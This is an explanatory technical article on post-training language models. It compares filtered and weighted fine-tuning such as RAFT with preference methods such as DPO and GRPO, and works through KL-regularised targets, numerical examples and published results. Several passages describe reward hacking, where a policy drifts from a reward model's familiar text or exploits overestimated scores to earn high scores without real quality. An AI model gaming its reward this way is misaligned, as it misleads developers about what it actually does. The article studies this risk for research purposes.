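# Weighted fine-tuning on scored outputs versus preference optimisation such as DPO: when each works and what negative examples add

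## How outputs are scored and what a model can learn from the scores

Training on scored outputs is a standard part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The model writes responses to prompts, a person or a program scores each one, and a training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. Weighted fine-tuning imitates the higher-scoring responses and gives lower-scoring ones little or no weight. Preference optimisation, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known form, also trains on the low-scoring responses, to make them less likely. Experiments disagree on how much this adds. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, noted that some earlier results suggested reinforcement learning on fresh samples was essential,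 while others suggested plain supervised training was enough.

### Policies and log-probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response given the prompt x, written π(y|x). A model viewed as a probability distribution over complete responses is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

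Products of many small numbers are awkward, so training works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Real responses are much longer. A response of a thousand tokens at 0.9 each has a log-probability of about −105, or a probability near 10⁻⁴⁶, even though each token's probability is fairly high.

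Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of prompts with given responses and raises the log-probability of those responses. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) writes the loss as the average of −log π over the target tokens. This loss has no term for bad responses. They can still lose probability, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so when some rise others must fall. But SFT does not control which ones fall. An update that directly lowers the log-probability of a particular response is called a *negative gradient*, and much of the debate over the two families of methods is about whether training needs one.

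### Where the scores come from

The oldest source of scores is human raters, who usually compare two responses instead of grading one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, point out that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. The comparisons are also noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two large projects in which pairs of annotators agreed only 68% of the time in one and 72% in the other.

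People cannot read every response that a training run produces, so developers fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. The usual recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 1 between two responses' scores means that raters pick the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means they pick it about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these percentages. A score from such a model therefore shows only how a response compares with others to the same prompt, and a zero or negative score does not mean that the response is bad.

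A *verifier* scores outputs with an automatic check instead of a judgement of quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes several. For mathematics, a program normalises the final answer, compares it with a reference answer using an algebra library, and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests and returns either the share passed or a 1 if all of them pass. For prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required format, the response scores 1 only if it meets every constraint. Because open-ended conversation has no answer key, the developers had another language model grade each response between 0 and 1.

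Rubrics are meant to give that kind of grading more structure. In the method described by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the sum of the weights met divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric has weights of 5 and 3 for two virtues and −4 for a fault, a response with only the first virtue and the fault scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. DeepSeek took rubrics further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The lab kept rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but for the others it dropped conventional reward models and trained the policy itself to act as a rubric-guided judge.

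Scores can be rough and still be useful for training, but a very weak judge can make a model worse. Plesner and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges, and used three frontier models to assess the results. Agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict which judge would produce the best policy. One inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced policies that averaged about one point out of a hundred below those from the best judge tested, and its grading cost was roughly 99% lower than that of the frontier models. The frontier models were too expensive to train against, so it is unknown what policies they would have produced. The smallest model, when trained against a very weak judge, ended well below where it had started.

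### Whose responses the model learns from

A score measures how good a response is, but where the response came from also matters. *On-policy* data are responses sampled from the model being trained, or from a very recent copy of it. *Off-policy* data come from an older version of the model, a different model, or people. The pairs used in the DPO stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model are an extreme case of off-policy data, because one outside model generated all the chosen responses and a much smaller one generated all the rejected ones.

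On-policy data show the model's current mistakes, but generating them takes a lot of compute. When the Olmo 3 developers ran reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent three quarters of their time waiting. Off-policy data can be stored and reused across many runs, but they may consist largely of responses the model would never have written.

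Nominally on-policy training is usually a little off-policy. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain that large systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and that numerical differences between the two produce different token probabilities from identical parameters. Systems that generate and train at the same time also add a lag, because the model has been updated by the time its samples arrive. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Over a long response, small per-token discrepancies compound, and a few samples with huge ratios can dominate a batch.

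### The goal the methods share

Korbak and colleagues show that maximising expected score alone is a poor goal for a language model. Even when the scores are perfect, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Rafailov and colleagues raise a second problem, which arises when the scores come from a reward model. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that text can produce responses with high scores and low quality. This is one form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

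The usual remedy is to charge for distance. Developers freeze a copy of the model as it stood before this stage, normally just after SFT, and call it the *reference model*, π_ref. The distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts probability where the reference had little. Like the log-probability it adds up token by token, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves, so the same drift per token costs more in a long response than in a short one. The goal for each prompt is then

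maximise  E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses from the policy and β > 0 sets the price of moving away. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, observes that this form covers training on human preferences and training on verifiers alike, with only the source of r differing.

The best policy for this goal has an exact formula. The derivation below follows Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback. Write out the KL term, take out a factor of −β, and let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β):

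E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · E_π[ log(π/π_ref) − r/β ]

= −β · E_π[ log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z) ) ] + β log Z

= −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z,  with π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, or

**π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)**

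The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A constant added to every score cancels in the rescaling, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

### Four answers to one prompt

In this example, a prompt has only four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their scores are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The higher an answer's score, the less likely the model is to produce it. The model's expected score is 0.12 + 0.105 + 0.05 = 0.275.

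At β = 0.5 the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.23, 4.06 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.500, 0.668, 0.608 and 0.369, which sum to Z = 2.145. Dividing each product by Z gives the target. The table also shows a higher and a lower β.

| Answer | Score | Reference | Target, β = 2 | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.430 | 0.233 | under 0.001 |
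| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.013 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.284 | 0.128 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.172 | 0.859 |
| Expected score | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.495 | 0.953 |

At β = 0.5 the best answer more than triples its probability but is still the least likely of the four, because its starting probability was so low. The worst answer loses more than half its probability but stays above zero. An answer gains probability only if its factor exceeds Z, which here means a score above β log Z, about 0.38. B scores 0.4, so its probability rises only slightly. An answer scoring 0.3 would lose probability even though its score is above the reference model's average of 0.275.

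The penalty also keeps the target from putting all its probability on D. A policy that always answered D would have an expected score of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference would be log 20, about 3.0, so its penalised total would be 1 − 0.5 × 3.0 = −0.5. The penalised total is 0.275 for the unchanged model and 0.38 for the target.

Developers can also change the reference during training. If they train to the target, use the resulting model as the new reference and repeat, the formula gives the same distribution after k rounds as a single round at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this and reports that the reward model's scores matched it in experiments, but that the true reward was significantly higher with reference resets than with a smaller β. The formula cannot explain this difference, so it must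 come from the path that training takes.

Not every current system includes the penalty. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The developers removed the term for Olmo 3, calling this common practice, and saw neither instability nor over-optimisation. Plesner and colleagues also trained without an effective penalty, while *V-Rubrics* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, still describes a frozen SFT copy as the reference. When β is zero, the formal optimum is the collapse onto D, but a run that stops after a limited number of steps may not reach it. The formula is therefore best used to compare the methods, not to predict where a given run will end up.

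### Three ways to approach the target

The model still has to be trained towards the target. For real prompts nobody can list all the responses or compute Z, so a method has to work from a finite sample, and weighted fine-tuning and DPO are two ways of doing that. Fan shows that SFT on responses drawn from the reference model, with each response's loss multiplied by exp(r/β), fits the policy to π*. DPO rearranges the same formula to express the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then adjusts those probabilities to match which response in each pair was better. Tajwar and colleagues note that the methods would all find the same optimal policy given complete coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. Neither is ever available, so the choice of loss matters. In a hundred samples from the example, D turns up about five times and A about fifty, and the methods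 differ in what they do with those fifty.

One approach is to imitate the good outputs. Training raises the probability of C and D and gives A a small weight or leaves it out, so that A's probability falls as theirs rise. A second approach, used by DPO, is to contrast good and bad outputs in pairs. Training on D against A raises D's probability relative to A's, and A enters the loss as the response to move away from. A third approach is to penalise bad outputs individually. Output A gets a negative weight because it scored below the model's average on that prompt.

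## The case for training only on good outputs

Imitating the better outputs is the simplest way to move a model towards the target distribution. The argument for doing only this is that training on good responses already makes bad ones less likely, so negative gradients would add risk but little benefit.

### Deriving the weighted loss

The target distribution is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). To train a policy towards it, weighted fine-tuning reduces the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over responses drawn from the target:

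KL(π* ‖ π) = E_π*[log π*(y|x)] − E_π*[log π(y|x)]

The first term does not depend on the policy. Minimising the divergence therefore means raising the average log-probability of responses drawn from the target. Nobody can sample from the target directly, but developers can sample from the reference model and correct for the difference. Substituting the formula for π* gives

−E_π*[log π(y|x)] = −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · (exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)) · log π(y|x)

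= −(1/Z(x)) · E_π_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/β) · log π(y|x) ]

For any one prompt, 1/Z(x) is a positive constant and does not move the minimum. Dropping it leaves

**L(π) = −E[ w(x,y) · log π(y|x) ], with w(x,y) = exp(r(x,y)/β)**

where the average runs over responses from the reference model. If every weight is 1, this is plain SFT. Across many prompts, dropping Z(x) does have an effect. A prompt on which the reference model already scores well has a large Z(x), so it counts for more in the simplified loss than in the exact one. A model that could fit every prompt separately would end in the same place either way, but a real model trades prompts off against each other.

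In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, a hundred samples from the reference model give answers A to D total weights of about 50, 67, 61 and 37. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match each answer's share of the total weight, and those shares are the target probabilities given earlier. Answer A, a bad answer, loses probability even though all fifty of its examples have positive weights, because each example of the other answers has a larger weight.

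The goal in the previous section corresponds to the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*). Both it and the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), reach zero only when the policy equals the target. They differ when the model cannot fit the target exactly, because minimising the forward divergence then pushes the policy to cover everything the target covers.

### A floor under the expected score

Filtered fine-tuning uses weights of 0 and 1, so it does not aim at π*. Its justification is a lower bound, which Qin and Springenberg (2025) set out in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Let R be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails, and let u be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the policy never produces a response that the reference model could not, its pass rate is

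J(π) = E_π[R] = E_π_ref[u · R]

For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this inside the average gives

J(π) ≥ E_π_ref[R · (1 + log u)] = E_π_ref[R · log π(y|x)] + constant

The constant is E_π_ref[R·(1 − log π_ref)], which training cannot change. The other term is the objective of filtered fine-tuning, the log-probability of the responses that passed. Raising this term raises the lower bound on the pass rate. Papers often omit the constant. This doesn't affect training, but without the constant the bound could never exceed zero, so it would guarantee nothing about the pass rate.

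The two sides of u ≥ 1 + log u are equal only at u = 1. When training starts, the policy is the reference model, so every ratio is 1 and the floor equals the true pass rate. Their slopes are also equal there, so the first small step of filtered fine-tuning points in the same direction as a step of reinforcement learning on the same samples. As the passing responses gain probability, their ratios rise above 1 and the true pass rate rises faster than the floor. If the cut-off in the four-answer example is 0.5, only C and D pass, and the pass rate starts at 0.20. Filtered fine-tuning ends with C at 0.75 and D at 0.25, both five times as likely as before. The true pass rate is then 1, but the floor is only 0.20 × (1 + log 5), or 0.52.

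The loose bound did no harm in that case, but it does when an action succeeds only some of the time. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two actions, one that earns a reward half the time and one that always earns it. If the reference policy chooses them equally often, the successes contain one instance of the unreliable action for every two of the reliable one. A policy that imitates the successes therefore still takes the unreliable action a third of the time and averages 0.83, while always taking the reliable action would average 1. For a language model, the unreliable action might be a line of reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer by luck.

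The developer can fix this by sampling again from the new policy and filtering again. Each round doubles the odds in favour of the reliable action, so its share goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Sampling again also makes the current policy the reference, which brings the floor back up to the true pass rate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise argues that without negative examples a policy tends to stay near its data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs fresh samples.

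Reweighting the old samples is an alternative to drawing new ones. Qin and Springenberg multiply each example's loss by the ratio of its probability under a lagging copy of the policy to its probability under the reference model. This tightens the bound but makes the weights more variable, so they have to be clipped or smoothed. Their model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and beat plain SFT on the same data. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) studied a related method that weights each example by the policy's current probability of producing it. With 10,000 medical training questions, this method lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average score from 31.4 to 29.2, as the policy drifted far from its starting point. Adding a small KL penalty raised the score to 42.0.

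### Where the method came from

The mathematics is older than language models. Qin and Springenberg trace it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and to reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal published in 2007 for controlling robots. Advantage-weighted regression followed in 2019, with weights that grow exponentially with an action's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than average. In 2020 Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta published an essay titled *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

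Language-model researchers took up the idea in 2022 with STaR. The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the developers trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. For difficult problems, they put the answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. As Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues recount in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), later methods mostly changed how the samples were drawn and used. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew several solutions per problem and trained once on the correct ones. ReST weighted its samples by reward. A successor, ReST-EM, restarted from the original model in every round, while RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) continued from the latest model.

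### One round of RAFT

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop with three steps. First, the current model writes K responses to each prompt in a batch. The main experiments used 2,048 prompts per batch and up to 32 responses per prompt. Next, a reward model scores the responses, and the program keeps only the best one for each prompt. Finally, ordinary SFT trains the model on those 2,048 responses, and the updated model starts the next round. The loop ends when the average score stops rising, which took 10 to 12 rounds with K at 16 or 32.

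The table applies this to the four-answer example with K = 4, assuming that each round of training exactly reproduces the frequencies of the kept answers. In the first round, A is kept only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.5⁴. D is kept if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴.

| Answer | Score | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.063 | under 0.001 |
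| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.347 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.412 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.560 |
| Expected score | | 0.275 | 0.608 | 0.860 |

Only the order of the scores affects the result. Doubling or squaring them would leave the probabilities unchanged, which makes RAFT less sensitive than most methods to how a reward model scales its output. The table also shows that nothing in the basic loop stops D from dominating. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that such methods limit drift only implicitly, through the number of training rounds. Dong and colleagues offer an explicit limit, which subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) from each score before ranking. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowered the final average reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

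The RAFT paper compared its method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, which trains a second network to predict scores. Both methods started from the same LLaMA-7B model, which had an average reward of 0.77. RAFT raised this to 2.29 and PPO to 2.08, or 2.16 with a weaker penalty but less fluent text. Human raters compared responses from RAFT and the first PPO model on 100 prompts, preferring RAFT's on 66 and PPO's on 14. The comparison was not quite even, because RAFT updated the whole model while memory limits restricted PPO to training a small set of added parameters.

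### Practical advantages

One advantage of training only on good outputs is that the weighted loss cannot fall below zero, since neither −log π(y|x) nor the weights are ever negative. A single negative weight removes that limit. With a weight of −1, as the probability of the penalised response falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and then to 10⁻⁸, its term in the loss goes from −4.6 to −9.2 to −18.4, and an optimiser can keep lowering it for as long as training lasts. DPO's loss also stays above zero, but it approaches zero only as the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes dropping the negative examples as a simple way to avoid the catastrophic failures they can cause.

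The data are also easier to collect. One scored response to a prompt is enough, such as an expert's answer, a conversation that a user rated highly or a program that passed its tests. A preference pair needs two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. If a model solves a problem in all four attempts, a verifier's scores can't be used to form a pair, but filtered fine-tuning can still use all four solutions.

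RAFT needs less hardware than PPO because it generates, scores and trains in separate stages. Dong and colleagues needed only one model in memory at a time, compared with four for PPO. A reference model is optional in RAFT, whereas DPO's loss requires log-probabilities from one. Developers can also read the selected responses before training on them, and may notice reward hacking. The responses can come from a stronger model than the one being trained. When Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on its own best outputs, its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21, but with LLaMA-7B's outputs it rose to 0.74.

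### How close it comes to reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for positive-only training is a comparison on mathematics problems in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The problems came from Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 with known answers. In every iteration, the model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier scored each response +1 or −1. The researchers tested the trained models on the benchmarks Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, averaging over 16 attempts at each problem.

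RAFT trained on the correct responses only. RAFT++ also adjusted for samples generated by a slightly older version of the model, by applying the standard probability-ratio correction to each token and clipping ratios far from 1. The main comparison was with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average score of a prompt's responses from each response's score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. Wrong answers therefore get negative weights whenever some of the others are right. The older and simpler Reinforce algorithm used the raw scores of +1 and −1. In iterative DPO, the model repeatedly generated new responses, which the developers turned into new preference pairs.

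| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | not reported |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 behind on LLaMA without training on wrong answers. This is the strongest evidence for training only on good outputs. The comparison with DPO provides weaker evidence. Xiong and colleagues ran iterative DPO with a separate codebase, so its 3.5-point deficit to RAFT may partly reflect differences in software and settings. RAFT++'s corrections alone added 3.8 points, and they don't involve negative examples. Nearly all of DPO's deficit also came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where it scored 31.2 against RAFT's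 40.8. DPO was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench.

The final averages don't show that RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first. It slowed at around iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had fallen much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues infer that the model had stopped trying varied lines of reasoning and so had little new to learn from, and that negative examples help to prevent this. One of their experiments suggests that negative examples aren't the only way to do so. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which allows larger increases in a token's probability, entropy held up better and RAFT++ did better late in training without any negative examples.

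They then tested variants of Reinforce on the LLaMA model to find out which negative examples were useful. The largest gain in reward came from discarding prompts on which every response was wrong. On such a prompt, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four responses and has no correct response to reinforce. Discarding prompts with only correct responses helped little. Their method Reinforce-Rej discards both kinds, and it averaged 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on LLaMA. GRPO also skips both kinds, because its weights are all zero when a prompt's scores are equal, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over Reinforce to this.

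One result does not fit that explanation well. Subtracting each prompt's average score from Reinforce's scores also cancels the update on all-wrong prompts, yet that variant did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. The ablation is good evidence that some negative examples hurt, but it does not show that wrong answers are useless, because Reinforce-Rej still trains on wrong answers to prompts with mixed results and scored highest on both models.

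### Replications and reversals

Samineni and colleagues ran a similar test on smaller models, also with fresh samples throughout. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 75.0% when trained only on correct responses and 78.2% with GRPO. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, training only on correct responses scored 44.0% against GRPO's 37.7% on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 53.6% against 71.4% on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored about the same on Countdown with either method. The near-tie that Xiong and colleagues found therefore holds for some tasks and models but not all.

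The reversal is clearer for agents that carry out tasks on websites. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports that RAFT++ fell short of GRPO on both model variants tested. On one variant, entropy dropped from 0.057 to 0.010 under RAFT++ but settled near 0.025 under GRPO. The researchers attribute this to RAFT++ not training against below-average attempts, but they did not run an experiment to isolate that factor.

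*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on number puzzles, training Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 problems. Filtered fine-tuning drew all its samples from the starting model at once, while GRPO drew new ones at each of 300 steps. GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher, even though Chaudhry tuned only filtered fine-tuning, over 27 runs. On problems that the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% and filtered fine-tuning 66.9%, about the same as the starting model's 67.3%.

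Stale samples explain part of that gap. When Chaudhry ran three rounds, sampling from the latest model each time, filtered fine-tuning recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The other 7.7 cannot all be attributed to negative examples, because GRPO also refreshed its samples a hundred times as often, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples. The filtered data also had few examples from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gains. In the mixed-difficulty set, these problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. Chaudhry does not think the result contradicts Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT resampled in every iteration and used far more problems. The result does count against the version of the method that needs the least compute, which samples once, filters and trains.

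The entropy explanation has also become less certain. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a GRPO variant whose entropy collapsed in one setting, then rose after the researchers fixed problems with numerical precision. Some earlier reports of collapse may therefore have been due more to software than to the algorithm. Software problems would not easily explain the difference between RAFT++ and GRPO in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, however, because they ran both in the same framework. *GRPODropout* (2026) suggests that some correct answers contribute to the loss of entropy. Removing certain correct responses that the model was already likely to give slowed that loss and improved GRPO's results. If the same holds without negative examples, choosing positive ones better could recover some of what RAFT++ loses late in training.

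Some developers now use filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn. *CUA-Master* (2026) fine-tuned a computer-operating agent on verified successes for several rounds, restarting each time from the same base model with a larger collection, and switched to reinforcement learning when progress levelled off. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical-world agents, went through reinforcement learning both before and after filtered fine-tuning. After the first reinforcement learning stage, its developers sampled four solutions per question from the improved model, kept those with sound reasoning and consistent answers, and trained a fresh copy on them. They used filtered fine-tuning at this stage because reinforcement learning on so many questions would have taken too much compute.

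## How to weight scored outputs and where to set the cut-off

RAFT keeps the best response to each prompt, STaR keeps every correct one, and the formula for the target distribution gives exponential weights. All three use the same loss, −E[w(x,y)·log π(y|x)], and differ only in how they compute the weight w. A policy that fits the weighted data exactly has the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by the response's average weight and then rescaled to sum to one. The weighting rule therefore sets the distribution that training moves towards, and it also determines how many samples substantially affect the result.

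### The main rules

Tajwar and colleagues give a general form in which a response's weight can depend on its own score and on the other responses sampled for the same prompt. In the table, r̄ is the model's average score on the prompt, so r − r̄ is the advantage.

| Rule | Weight | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential in score | exp(r/β) | β |
| Linear in score | r, for scores of zero or more | where zero lies |
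| Exponential in advantage | exp((r − r̄)/β), often with an upper limit | β and the limit |
| Binary advantage filter | 1 if r > r̄, otherwise 0 | how to estimate r̄ |
| Top-k per prompt | 1 for the k best of n responses, otherwise 0 | k and n |
| Fixed threshold | 1 if r ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | τ |
| Quantile | 1 for the top share q of all scores, otherwise 0 | q |

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023), which introduced ReST-EM, derives several of these rules from one argument. Suppose each response either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success is proportional to f(r), where f never decreases as the score r rises. Among the successes, a response y then appears in proportion to π(y|x)·f(r(x,y)), so training on the successes means weighting each sample by f(r). Setting f(r) = r gives linear weights, f(r) = exp(r) gives exponential weights, and a function that jumps from 0 to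 1 at τ gives a threshold. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, linear weighting is the same as keeping only the responses that score 1.

The effect of linear weights depends on where the score scale puts zero. In the four-answer example, they remove answer A because it scores 0, and the expected score rises from 0.275 to 0.62. If 1 were added to every score, A would still have a probability of 39%, and the expected score on the original scale would reach only 0.35. Exponential weights give the same policy in both cases because the added constant cancels. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, so linear weights suit verifiers better than reward models.

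### What β does to the sample

With exponential weights, β controls how much a difference in score counts. At β = 2, a response that scores 1 point higher gets 1.65 times the weight. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The weights become equal as β grows, which turns the method into plain SFT, while only the top-scoring responses matter as β approaches zero.

A small β also wastes data. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

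**n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²**

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight dominates. For a typical hundred samples from the four-answer example, it is 97 at β = 2, 64 at β = 0.5 and 7 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the roughly five copies of D carry 86% of the total weight. Another hundred samples might contain two copies of D or nine, which would change the trained policy.

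Capping the weights reduces this problem. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, a method for training simulated robots on recorded data, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) capped exponential weights at 20. The same cap on the four answers at β = 0.1 would raise the effective sample size from 7 to 55. But the uncapped weights of B, C and D are 55, 1,097 and 22,026, so all three would be reduced to 20, and the rule would be almost the same as a threshold that excludes only A.

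No value of β corrects for luck in the scores, so exponential weights can over-reward an unreliable action, as filtering did in Qin and Springenberg's example. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training a second network to predict each action's average payoff and computing the weights from its predictions. The best β also depends on how accurate the highest scores are. In tests on selecting robot actions at run time, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that very sharp selection favoured actions with overestimated scores, while very soft selection left useful information unused.

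### Three rules on the four answers

The table compares exponential weights, best-of-4 and a fixed cut-off of 0.6 on the four-answer example, assuming the policy fits the weighted data exactly. The last column shows the smallest KL divergence at which any policy could reach the same expected score. Exponential weights always achieve this minimum, because their target distribution maximises expected score minus β times the KL divergence.

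| Rule | A | B | C | D | Expected score | KL from reference | Lowest possible KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.284 | 0.172 | 0.495 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.0625 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 0.608 | 0.566 | 0.508 |
| Cut-off at 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.775 | 1.61 | 1.16 |

Best-of-4 comes close to the minimum, even though it uses only the order of the scores. Its drift also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) quotes a result by Beirami and colleagues that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. That limit is 0.64 for n = 4 and 2.5 for n = 32, so eight times as many samples roughly quadruples it.

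The cut-off gives the highest expected score of the three but moves much further than it needs to. Its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. If a share P of the reference model's responses pass, filtering multiplies the probability of each passing response by 1/P. The log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is then log(1/P) for every response the new policy can produce, and so is its average:

**KL(filtered policy ‖ π_ref) = log(1/P)**

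Here P, the fraction of responses kept, is 0.2, so the drift is log 5, or 1.61. Keeping half of all responses gives a drift of 0.69, keeping a tenth gives 2.3 and keeping a hundredth gives 4.6. The cut-off is inefficient because it leaves C three times as likely as D, although D is better, and removes B entirely. Exponential weights with β near 0.2 would reach the same expected score with D at 48% and B still at 15%. The cut-off's extra drift may do little harm with a reliable verifier, but with a reward model it raises the risk of reward hacking.

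### Easy prompts count for more

Most training sets mix easy and hard prompts, and raw scores give the easy ones more influence. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the developer draws ten responses to each. A filter on correctness keeps nine examples of the easy problem and one of the hard problem. Exponential weights at β = 0.5 reduce the imbalance, but the easy problem's responses still have a total weight of 67, against 16 for the hard one's.

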